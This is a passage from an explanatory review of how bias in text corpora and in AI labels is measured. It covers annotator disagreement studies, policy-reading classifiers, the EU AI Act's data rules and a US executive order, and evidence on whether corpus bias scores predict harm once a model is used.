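A criterion is unstable if annotators often split over it when at least one of them thinks it applies. Other cases are left out because most criteria seldom apply, and agreement that they don't apply would hide the splits. Suppose five annotators check 100 articles for the rule against introducing women by their relation to a man. They all agree that 90 articles don't break it, and they split three to two on each of the other ten, so only four of the ten possible pairs of annotators agree on each of those. The average agreement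 is 94% over all 100 articles but 40% over the ten disputed ones.

Two criteria overlap if they tend to apply to the same texts. Rair and colleagues measure this in each direction:

overlap from q to r = (texts where both q and r apply) / (texts where q applies)

If 20 articles introduce women by their relation to a man, 50 describe women's appearance and 18 do both, then 90% of the first group also belong to the second, and 36% of the second also belong to the first. Adding a rule against the first practice to a rule against the second would catch only two more articles, and a developer who scored articles by counting broken rules would count 18 of them twice.

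Rair and colleagues tried the test on sales documents. Experts had wanted to sort the sentences in these documents by the kind of benefit promised. A few criteria caused most of the instability, and nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one. The method shows the developer which rule to examine, but not whether a split comes from a vague rule or from a real difference of opinion.

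Annotators could also record which rule they applied to each text. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) says datasets almost never preserve this information, and names a project on antisemitism as the only earlier one to require it. An article could then be labelled "discriminatory under rule 4", and someone who rejected that rule could discard those labels and keep the rest.

### Classifiers that read a policy

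Because a conventional classifier learns only from labelled examples, a developer who changes the rule has to relabel the examples and train again. Language models make another design possible:

1. The user writes a policy that defines the labels and gives the rules for choosing between them.
2. The software puts the policy and the text to be judged into the model's prompt.
3. The model works through the rules and returns a label, usually with an explanation.

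In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of freely downloadable models trained to classify text by a policy the user supplies. The user can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still be more accurate for a particular policy.

The design is unusually well suited to giving verdicts under a named rule. A historian and a chatbot developer could run the same corpus through the same model, each with their own policy, and see which articles break both policies and which break only one. By contrast, many ready-made filters come with their own policies. Hida and colleagues ran two of them, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard, on their chatbots' answers, but treated the scores only as a rough reference because the filters' policies did not match the study's definition of bias.

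Their own judge, gpt-4o-mini with pages of rules, is also a policy-reading classifier, and its results show how hard such a system is to check. It agreed with the majority of the three annotators on 79% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.31. These figures imply that the annotators called only about a sixth of the answers biased, so a judge that labeled every answer unbiased would have matched the majority about as often. The model also dates from 2024, and current models may follow long policies much better.

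In a second round, the annotators reviewed the answers on which they had disagreed with the model. They saw its label and explanation, then decided whether the label was acceptable. Agreement between the model and the majority rose from 79% to 97%. The model may have applied the rules correctly where the annotators had missed something, or the rules may have allowed either label. A fluent explanation may also have persuaded the annotators. Hida and colleagues rightly warn against reading the 97% as an independent measure of agreement. A developer who wants an independent measure should collect the human labels before anybody sees the model's.

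### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

Legislators can also choose a standard and write it down. The European Union's AI Act does this for the data behind high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. *Article 10*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, ties nearly every requirement to the system's intended purpose. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for that purpose. Their statistical properties must suit the people the provider intends the system to be used on, and the data must take account of the place and setting of that use.

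The provider must also examine the data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. It must formulate assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, which comes close to naming a reference distribution.

Article 10 thus supports the claim by Urchs and colleagues that a verdict depends on the use. Under the Act, the question of whether the *taz* archive is acceptable arises only when somebody uses it to develop a high-risk system. The answer could differ between a program that sorts job applications in Berlin and one that does so in Vienna. It could also depend on the provider's other data, because a provider may meet the requirements with a combination of datasets. A lopsided corpus might pass if a second one balanced it.

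Urchs and colleagues withhold verdicts because the developer of the detector doesn't know the intended use. The Act instead makes the provider of the finished system responsible for the verdict, who knows the use and has to state it in the instructions and technical documentation. This gives the provider some control over the standard, since a narrower purpose calls for narrower data.

The Act doesn't give a figure for "sufficiently representative". Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, and a provider who follows the official ones will be presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

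Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain products that other EU laws already regulate. So although Article 10 is law, providers don't have to comply with it yet.

The same amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept the duty to look for bias and changed the rules on the data people may use to find it. A report on how a corpus treats ethnic or religious groups may need personal data that EU privacy law specially protects. (Gender is not on the protected list, so counting women and men doesn't raise this problem.) The original Article 10 let providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases. A new Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use those systems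 and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models.

The conditions are strict. The processing must be necessary, other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, must be inadequate, and the organisation must delete the protected data once it has corrected the bias. Article 4a permits the newly included organisations to search for bias but doesn't require them to.

### Why EU courts judge case by case

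Article 10 refers providers to "discrimination prohibited under Union law". *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) reviews European legislation and court decisions and concludes that the law deliberately sets no general numerical threshold for discrimination. EU legislators wrote the law in general terms so that it could work in countries with different histories and legal systems.

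A court therefore has to decide in each case who belongs to the disadvantaged group, whom to compare them with, how serious the harm is, and which evidence to admit. It may also consider whether a disparity reflects a wider injustice in the country concerned and whether the defendant can justify the disparity. Wachter and colleagues call this approach contextual equality. They argue that software can't reproduce it, because the law leaves these partly moral and political choices to judges.

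They also see its drawbacks. Courts have used contradictory statistical tests, and protection varies across Europe. If companies that automate their decisions can also choose how to measure fairness, they can pick the measure that makes them look best. Writing down a standard is therefore not enough, because a company can openly publish a rule that suits it. Critics will know what they object to, but they may have no power to change the rule.

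Wachter and colleagues want every court to see the same basic statistic, which they call conditional demographic disparity. In a hiring case, it compares women's share of the rejected applicants with their share of the successful ones, among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect, such as the job they applied for. In its usual form, people fall into subgroups by that respect, and the statistic is

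conditional disparity = sum over subgroups r of (n_r / n) × (D_r − A_r)

Here n_r is the number of people in subgroup r, n is the total, D_r is the group's share of the people in the subgroup who lost out, and A_r is its share of those who succeeded.

The calculation works for a newspaper as well. Suppose one mentions 400 people, half of them in articles on politics and half in articles on crime, and the people who "lose out" are those it doesn't quote:

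| | Women among people quoted | Women among people not quoted | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 40 of 160 (25%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 0 |
| Crime | 20 of 40 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) | 0 |
| Both topics | 60 of 200 (30%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 15 points |

Overall, women make up a larger share of the people who go unquoted. The difference vanishes within each topic, so the conditional disparity is zero. The newspaper could argue that it treats women and men alike and that reporters quote fewer people in crime stories. A critic could reply that the newspaper shouldn't control for topic, because writing about women mainly in connection with crime is part of the unequal treatment. We can't settle by arithmetic whether to compare people within topics, and a judge in a hiring case would face the same question about job types.

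The statistic gives a judge comparable evidence of a possible disparity and shows what the comparison holds constant. It doesn't establish how large a disparity must be to be unlawful. Wachter and colleagues want consistent procedures for assessing cases but not a uniform interpretation of them, and they warn that a threshold fixed in software would shift power from courts to developers. Their proposal resembles a discrimination report with an official format, except that someone with legal authority must then reach a verdict.

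A developer's written rule lacks that authority. People who lose a discrimination case can appeal, and voters can elect a parliament that changes the law, but someone who dislikes a company's definition of a discriminatory text can usually only complain. Writing the rule down makes a verdict easier to check, but whether people have reason to accept the verdict also depends on who made the rule and how they can contest it.

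### When official standards conflict

Governments with that authority can still choose different standards. In July 2025, President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, meaning developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers. The order treats "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an ideology that distorts answers, for example when a model changes the race or sex of historical figures. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on writing the two principles into agency contracts.

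In the 2026 amendments, EU legislators justify finding and correcting bias as a way to protect people from harm, including discrimination. Both the EU and the US government say they oppose bias, but the EU is mainly worried that data will lead a system to treat some people worse, while the US government, in its order, is mainly worried that developers will sacrifice accuracy to a social goal.

The same change to a corpus can remove a bias by one standard and introduce one by another. Suppose women make up 20% of the engineers in a training corpus, as they do in the country's workforce, and a developer adds text until they make up half. For a recruitment tool in the EU, this might be a suitable way to stop it from rejecting qualified women. But if the same text led a chatbot to tell an American official that half of the country's engineers were women, the answer would fail the truth-seeking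 test.

The two sets of rules need not conflict in practice. Article 10 covers the data behind high-risk systems, while the American order covers the answers of language models that federal agencies buy. A developer could balance the data for the recruitment tool and still make sure the chatbot reported the employment figures correctly. Some failures, such as false claims that women are worse engineers, would count against a model under both sets of rules.

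## Whether disagreement reflects values or mistakes

The chance of getting a gold standard for bias depends on why annotators disagree. If they are careless or the instructions are vague, a developer can get better labels by training them or rewriting the instructions. If their values differ, more careful annotation will only measure the disagreement more accurately, and the labels won't show which side, if either, is right.

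### Resolvable and irreducible disagreement

Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, lists five commonly cited sources of disagreement. Better design can resolve four of them, and she considers the fifth irreducible. Her research is on political images, so the examples below apply her categories to newspaper articles.

| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping categories | An article is both "stereotyping" and "insulting", but annotators may choose only one | Redefine the categories |
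| Poor or incomplete material | Annotators see a sentence without the article around it | Supply the context or drop the item |
| Task design | The form offers only "yes" and "no" to people who would answer "slightly" | Redesign the form |
| Varying reliability | Some annotators misread who is speaking | Give accurate annotators more weight |
| Identity | Supporters of two parties judge a profile of a politician differently | None; keep each group's answers |

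Belay and colleagues list ambiguity in the text as a separate source of disagreement. A sarcastic remark can have two defensible readings even when the instructions are clear, and people who choose different readings may still share the same values.

Sirotkina calls the boundary a continuum and accepts that one disagreement can have several sources. But her last category is a poor definition of irreducible disagreement, because members of the same group can hold different values and a whole group can make the same mistake. For example, speakers of African American English use some words affectionately that outsiders may take for insults. An annotator who doesn't know the dialect and labels a friendly post hateful has made a mistake, even if most people of the same background would do the same.

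### Attitudes and moral concerns

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five merely contained swearwords. The participants got no definitions, because the researchers wanted their own opinions. They also answered questions about their attitudes, several of which predicted how racist they found the prejudiced posts:

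| Attitude | Correlation with racism ratings |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.53 |
| Support for unrestricted speech | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Altruism | 0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 |

A correlation of −0.57 means that the scale for racist beliefs accounts for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. Demographic differences were smaller. Women rated the posts as more racist than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation, and Black and White participants did not differ significantly. Attitudes were weaker predictors of ratings for the other posts. Traditionalism best predicted how offensive people found swearwords, with a correlation of 0.25, and racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with the racism ratings of posts in African American English.

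A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, was closer to ordinary annotation. Raters' racist beliefs and their belief that hate speech is harmful again predicted how racist they rated prejudiced posts. Their politics, race and gender were not significant predictors.

This is good evidence that the disagreement isn't random, but weaker evidence that it is about values, because the scale for racist beliefs partly measures whether people deny that racial inequality exists, which is a question of fact. One of the prejudiced posts read "I don't get government benefits just for being white". Someone might find it harmless because of a false belief about who receives benefits. Correct information could in principle change that person's label, although such beliefs are much harder to correct than a misunderstanding of the instructions.

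The largest study to directly measure moral concerns, *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries. Each participant rated the offensiveness of 40 English social media comments, from a pool of 4,554, on a five-point scale. They then answered 36 questions about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity.

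*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same data, found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of world regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Chinese-influenced part of Asia to 1.19 in the Arab countries. But region accounted for only 0.7% of the variance in ratings and country for 2.9%, while differences between individuals accounted for 39.5%.

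Moral concerns explain some of these individual differences. A person who scored one point higher on care than the average for their country rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for purity. Two people in the same country at opposite ends of the care scale, which runs from 1 to 5, would therefore differ by about 0.56 points. This effect probably accounts for a small part of the 39.5%. The rest could include differences in values that the questionnaire doesn't cover and in habits such as avoiding the top of any scale.

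The 2024 paper sorted participants into six groups with similar moral profiles. If shared values produced shared judgments, agreement within these groups should be high, but it ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect. In the most cohesive group, agreement was 0.18 among members and 0.12 between members and outsiders. In the group that endorsed the moral statements least, members agreed with outsiders slightly more than with each other. The researchers had chosen half the comments because earlier raters were likely to disagree about them, so agreement on ordinary comments would probably be higher.

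Some of the disagreement may also come from guessing. Participants could answer that they didn't understand a comment. Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. Since the comments were in English, it seems unlikely that Americans and Australians understood them least. Participants elsewhere may instead have rated more comments that they misunderstood. A translation or a note on context could have prevented this.

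### Values inferred from earlier ratings

A questionnaire may ask about the wrong values. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values that might explain them. The raters did not state these values themselves. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings.

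The researchers measured how much each kind of information about a rater reduced the model's average prediction error, using a loss like the cross-entropy described earlier. Suppose the loss is 0.60 with no information about the rater, 0.50 with the rater's earlier ratings and 0.53 with only the profile. The earlier ratings then reduce the loss by 0.10 and the profile reduces it by 0.07, so the profile keeps 70% of the useful information.

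The real profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in each of the four largest datasets. They also predicted better than demographic details in four of the five datasets that included such details. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology were highly informative. In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, sorting people into just two profiles kept 60% of the useful information. One profile described a "high tolerance for offensive language" and the other a sensitivity to possible harm. With four profiles, each contained a similar mix of demographic groups.

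Random carelessness could not produce this result, since nobody can predict random errors from earlier ones. But someone who misread the instructions in the same way throughout would also get a profile, and it might predict that person's labels very well. Calling the profiles "values" therefore assumes, in part, that the disagreement isn't a mistake. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings and that the model may guess one.

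### Why demographic groups predict so little

If values vary with age, gender and education, a detector could use these details to predict how somebody would label a text. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this on 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 Americans. Their basic model had a separate output for each annotator. A second version added a component shared by everyone in the same demographic group, and a third kept these components but assigned people to groups at random.

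The real groups were no better than the random ones. For women's ratings, the macro-F1 was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. Grouping by age, education or sexual orientation gave no significant improvement either. The paper's title refers to the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. Women might on average find a comment more toxic than men do, but that average is a poor basis for predicting what a particular woman will think of it.

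The basic model had already learned from each person's own ratings, so demographics could only add what those ratings didn't reveal. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, removed this limitation. They trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, and tested it in two ways:

- **New texts, known annotators.** Age, gender, race and education improved the predictions slightly, and an identification number for each annotator improved them much more. Giving the model both was no better than giving it the number alone.
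- **New annotators.** Demographic details made almost no difference.

The small improvement for known annotators came mainly from people whose combination of details was unique in the data. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. For combinations that many annotators shared, the details did not consistently help.

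These findings fit the evidence on attitudes better than they may seem to. Sap and colleagues also found that race and gender mattered less than beliefs, and neither of Orlikowski and colleagues' studies included political views. Sirotkina's data show how much this omission could matter. She split each image's raters into random halves and compared the gap between two groups in one half with the gap in the other. The two gaps correlated at 0.74 for Democrats and Republicans but only 0.27 for age groups and 0.20 for women and men. The gender gap was this inconsistent even with about 65 raters per image, so a developer with five women and five men per article should be very cautious about inferring a gender difference from their votes.

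More detailed personal information doesn't necessarily help predict people's judgments. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) studied a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The data included 212,000 verdicts by 13,000 users and 3.6 million of the users' other comments. The researchers sorted personal statements into demographics, experiences, attitudes and relationships, and gave them to a model that predicted each user's verdict.

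No type of statement worked better than a sample of unfiltered comments. In tests on new disputes, a model that saw five comments on similar subjects was right 71.4% of the time, but about 70% of all verdicts cleared the person who asked, so always guessing that verdict would have done almost as well. The sorting was also imperfect, as 17 of the 100 "attitudes" comments checked by hand were not clear personal statements. The study therefore shows that it is hard to extract relevant attitudes from what people happen to write about themselves, not that attitudes are irrelevant.

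### Separating careless labels from group differences

The older methods that assume one true label per text make a minority with a view of its own look unreliable. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, assume one true label per group instead. Each annotator either gives the group's label or labels carelessly:

P(annotator j gives label a to text i) = θ_j × [1 if a is the group's label for text i, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ_j) × ξ_j(a)

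Here θ_j is the probability that annotator j is paying attention, and ξ_j(a) is the probability that they choose label a when not paying attention. An annotator with θ = 0.8 who otherwise picks "offensive" or "not offensive" at random gives the group's label with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The method estimates the groups' labels and the annotators' attentiveness together.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated annotators whose attentiveness they knew. Its estimates of attentiveness correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes a single true label. Five labels per text were enough to recover the minority's view 92% of the time when the minority made up 30% of the annotators, but even fifteen labels were not enough when it made up 10%.

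On real data, removing careless labels while keeping group differences improved predictions of how politeness ratings were distributed within each group, but it did not significantly improve predictions for offensiveness. After reading the comments, Ivey and colleagues concluded that people disagreed about offensiveness for reasons unrelated to their group, such as whether swearing makes a friendly remark offensive.

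The politeness result is compatible with *Beyond Demographics*, in which Orlikowski and colleagues used ratings from the same source and found demographics of almost no use for predicting new annotators' individual ratings. Ivey and colleagues predicted how a group's ratings would be distributed, and a group can have a predictable average even though its members vary widely.

The method also can't show that a dissenter is mistaken. A woman who disagrees with most other women for good reasons counts as careless, because the model allows each group only one view. The method separates errors from values only if people in each group the developer has chosen share the same values, and the other studies suggest that they often don't.

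### A test that could tell the two apart

A researcher could learn more by changing the conditions and seeing which disagreements disappear:

1. Ask the same people to label the same texts twice, some weeks apart.
2. Clarify the rule and ask again.
3. Let the annotators discuss their reasons, then have them label new texts alone.
4. For each text that still divides them, ask separately whether it breaks the rule and whether they personally think it discriminatory.

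The first step measures carelessness. Suppose each annotator has a settled view of every article but presses the wrong button with probability e. The two sets of labels then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

self-agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An error rate of about 5% gives a self-agreement of 90%. Two people who shared every view would also agree on 90% of the articles, since their errors are just as common. If they agree on only 70%, carelessness doesn't explain the gap. Let d be the share of articles on which their settled views differ. On those articles they agree only when exactly one of them makes an error, which happens 10% of the time:

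0.70 = 0.90 × (1 − d) + 0.10 × d

So d is 0.25, meaning they truly differ on a quarter of the articles. The calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answers and that everyone makes errors equally often. It also counts a persistent misreading of the rule as a settled view, so the other steps are necessary.

Researchers seldom take even the first step, which is to check whether annotators agree with themselves. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports no known earlier check of this kind in work on hate speech. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes a study that included one. Annotators looked for techniques of social influence and labelled some texts both before and after the main task. Because they gained experience in between, a changed label could mean that they had learned something rather than been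 careless.

In other studies, some annotators were consistently stricter than their colleagues. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six annotators looked for hostility to immigrants in TikTok comments. One flagged 34% to 37% of the items in both the pilot and the main study, while the others flagged 16% to 29%. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators gave the same answer on 62% of items. Agreement fell to 39% in the next round, when a newcomer worked with two experienced annotators. The newcomer flagged 66.7% of the items, and the other two flagged 30.0% and 24.7%. These rates mean the newcomer disagreed with each of them on more than a third of the items, even if all three ranked the items in the same order.

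An annotator may apply a stricter threshold because of a misunderstanding, such as taking "stigma" to include any mention of illness, or because of a value, such as thinking it worse to miss a harmful post than to flag a harmless one. Asking the annotators to rank the texts would show whether they disagree only about the threshold.

Clarifying the rule usually reduces disagreement, as it did when Röttger and colleagues gave annotators detailed guidelines. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) describes a similar comparison with 24 annotators. One group applied the definition in Malta's criminal code. The other answered narrower questions, such as whether a comment was negative and whether it targeted a minority, and the researchers inferred a verdict from the answers. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.54 with the legal definition and 0.69 with the narrower questions.

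Lighter guidance reduces disagreement less. Davani and colleagues gave half of their participants a definition of "extremely offensive" language. Regional differences were somewhat smaller in this half but remained significant. The definition covered only the top of the scale, so this was a weak test of how much clearer instructions could reduce disagreement. Sap and colleagues cite *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), a study of German tweets about refugees, as evidence that annotators disagree widely even when they have a definition.

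Discussion can greatly increase agreement between annotators. For *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), people who knew Myanmar's politics labelled 100 posts a day for four days. They worked in pairs, labelling the same posts independently and giving each other feedback between rounds. Average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93%. Hate speech was rare, however, and two people who flag almost nothing will agree on most posts. The students who labelled the BABE sentences also discussed their labels, but their agreement stayed low.

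After discussion or a clearer rule, an annotator may understand the rule for the first time, or she may only set aside her own opinion to apply it. The fourth step distinguishes these cases. If she says that an article doesn't break the rule but is still discriminatory, the annotators' values still differ and the labels just don't show it.

Each study covers only part of this test. The method of Rair and colleagues finds the criteria that divide annotators, but it doesn't track who cast each vote, so it can't distinguish annotators who waver from two camps that each vote consistently. If annotators waver, the developer should probably rewrite the criterion. If they form two camps, the developer should ask both for their reasons, which may reflect two readings of an unclear word or two views about what is fair.

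Present evidence suggests that disagreement doesn't all come from values, because clearer rules and discussion remove much of it, at least when annotators agree to apply a shared rule. It also doesn't seem to be mostly carelessness, because people's attitudes and earlier labels predict their judgments too well. We don't yet know how much disagreement would remain among attentive people who understood the question and knew the relevant facts.

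### From offensive sentences to whole corpora

Most of these studies concern offensive comments of a few sentences, so their results may overstate or understate how much disagreement about a corpus reflects values rather than mistakes.

Judging a corpus from a discrimination report removes some sources of error, since readers don't have to work out whether a remark is sarcastic and they all see the same counts. But each reader still has to choose a reference distribution, so values should explain more of the disagreement than they do in the studies of comments.

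But reports can also cause mistakes that a single comment can't. A reader may confuse the number of women with the number of times the newspaper mentions them, or overlook that the software left out people without a pronoun. Two readers who seem to have different values may just have understood the figures differently. Researchers could check whether this is so by taking readers of the *taz* report through the same steps: asking them twice, explaining the markers, letting them discuss the results, and then asking which reference distribution each thinks the newspaper should meet.

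## Whether a corpus can be judged before its use is known

People who understand a discrimination report equally well may still choose different reference distributions, because they have different uses in mind. Urchs and colleagues therefore think nobody can judge a corpus until they know how it will be used. A curator, the person who selects texts for a corpus, could reasonably disagree if the same texts did harm in nearly every use, or if corpora with bad bias scores reliably led to software that treats people badly.

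### One newspaper archive, four uses

Suppose a library has digitised 100,000 newspaper articles from the 1950s. They name 200,000 people, of whom 30,000 are women. In 10,000 of the articles the writer stereotypes women, for instance by introducing a chemist as a "pretty mother of two". Those articles name 20,000 people, including 12,000 women. A curator is thinking of deleting them:

| | All articles | After deletion |
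|---|---|---|
| People named | 200,000 | 180,000 |
| Women among them | 30,000 (15%) | 18,000 (10%) |
| Women named in stereotyped articles | 12,000 | 0 |

The deletion gets rid of the stereotypes but makes women even scarcer. Whether that is an improvement depends on who wants the archive.

A historian studying how a newspaper wrote about women needs its stereotyped articles as evidence. For her, a missing year or a badly scanned page would be a defect. Deleting the stereotyped articles would create another, because she would conclude that the newspaper ignored women but seldom belittled them.

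A company training a general writing assistant would object to text that leads the assistant to describe women by their looks unprompted. Deleting that text might help, but it might also make the assistant worse at helping a novelist imitate a newspaper from 1955. The effect could be too small to notice. At 400 tokens each, the articles total 40 million tokens, and *Dolma* (2024) describes a training corpus 75,000 times that size.

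A developer training a detector of sexist language can't delete the stereotyped articles, because the detector needs them as examples. For this use, the corpus's defect is that it has too few other articles about women. Women are 60% of the people in the stereotyped articles and 10% in the rest, so the detector could learn to flag an article merely because it mentions women.

A developer training a hiring tool would worry that the archive associates skilled jobs with men. Deleting the stereotyped articles might strengthen that association, because the article about the "pretty mother of two" was one of the few to mention a female chemist.

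The historian can judge the archive by reading it. The three developers also need to know how the text will affect their software, which is harder to find out.

### Whether bias scores predict harm in use

For several years, researchers assumed that lowering a word embedding's bias score would make the software that used it fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made embeddings more or less biased by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving the words around in a finished embedding. The text they removed, which included sentences about talented housekeepers who were women, was similar to the stereotyped articles in the archive.

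The researchers then used each embedding in a program that linked pronouns to people or detected hate speech, and measured how much better the program worked for one group than for another. Across hundreds of programs in English and Spanish, the association-test score did not reliably predict this gap. In the pronoun task, the score and the gap were moderately correlated for one common type of embedding but not for another. In English hate speech detection, the score and the gap in recall rose together when the researchers altered the finished embedding, but moved in opposite directions when they altered the text. A curator who deleted stereotyped sentences could therefore have improved the score while making the program less fair.

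One of their side results is a bigger problem for judging a corpus in advance, because the corpus alone didn't even determine which group the detector would serve better. Before any alteration, they trained both types of embedding on the same tweets. With one type, the detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, and with the other it was 4 points lower.

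Later studies found stronger correlations under narrower conditions. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis with word lists taken from the application's own test, and reports a moderate to high correlation for pronouns but still little or none for hate speech. Even an embedding with a bias score of zero left a gap of about 0.1 in F1 on the pronoun test. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), some of the bias scores tested correlated strongly with bias in a task where language models guess people's occupations from their biographies. But in *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation disappeared when the researchers computed the bias score on a different dataset from the one used to test the application.

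Bias scores seem to predict harm best when they measure almost the same thing as the application. A curator can't choose such a score without knowing the application. A historian studying bias in human texts doesn't have this problem, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend association tests for that purpose.

Those experiments used older and simpler software. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, ran a similar test on eight recent language models, using Chilean surnames that suggest social class. The test had two parts:

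1. The models had to divide 100 points among possible backgrounds for a person with a given surname, such as universities of different prestige. Seven of the eight gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones. The difference was 62 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash.
2. The models scored 192 invented candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with an elite surname and with a common one, and with the same qualifications both times.

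In five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the surname changed the scores by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, the limit Abdullah X had set in advance for a negligible effect. The other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names, but two of the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. The strength of a model's associations correlated only weakly with its favouritism (0.20), and that figure is very uncertain because it comes from only eight models.

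This is good evidence that a model can encode a stereotype without applying it, but it doesn't show that hiring tools are fair. The invented candidates came with clear evidence of their merits, and a model may rely more on a name when it has little other information. Abdullah X also cites earlier audits in which language models changed their hiring and salary recommendations according to the applicant's name. The hiring tool's developer has to test it, whatever score the archive gets.

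### What models keep from their training text

A corpus could still shape a model's behaviour in ways that these scores miss. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked for such an effect from C4, a corpus of 365 million web pages used to train several well-known models. They asked one of those models 294,000 questions that each required a choice between people from two ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab".

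The match is suggestive, but Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link. The gap also varied by source. It was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles.

Developers train a language model in at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. In finetuning, it learns from a much smaller set of examples how to follow instructions. If finetuning could erase anything the model learned in pretraining, curators of pretraining text would have less reason to worry about stereotypes.

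In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data, running each combination three times with different random settings. They then measured 32 cognitive biases in every finetuned model. Most were general errors of reasoning, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, but they also included stereotyping.

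Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same finetuning data. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping them by finetuning data scored 0.03, on a scale from 0 (no separation between groups) to 1 (perfect separation). Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped a good deal, but a program that searched for the best grouping without knowing the models' history did no better than grouping by pretraining. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that people outside the study had finetuned.

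This finding makes it risky for a curator to assume that finetuning will correct everything. It is weaker evidence about which texts to remove, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues explain that the direct test would be to pretrain the same model on different corpora, but they considered this too expensive. Other researchers have run that test on smaller models, studying toxic text instead of cognitive biases.

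### What a list of banned words removed from C4

The makers of C4 deleted every page containing a word from a list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad words", originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. This removed about 30 million pages, or one in 13. Dodge and colleagues reconstructed the deleted pages and examined them.

- **Topic.** They grouped 100,000 deleted pages by subject. Only 31% were in groups that were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics.
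- **People mentioned.** Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to disappear with the deleted pages. In a small sample that they read, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.
- **Dialect.** They used software to estimate the variety of English on each page. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

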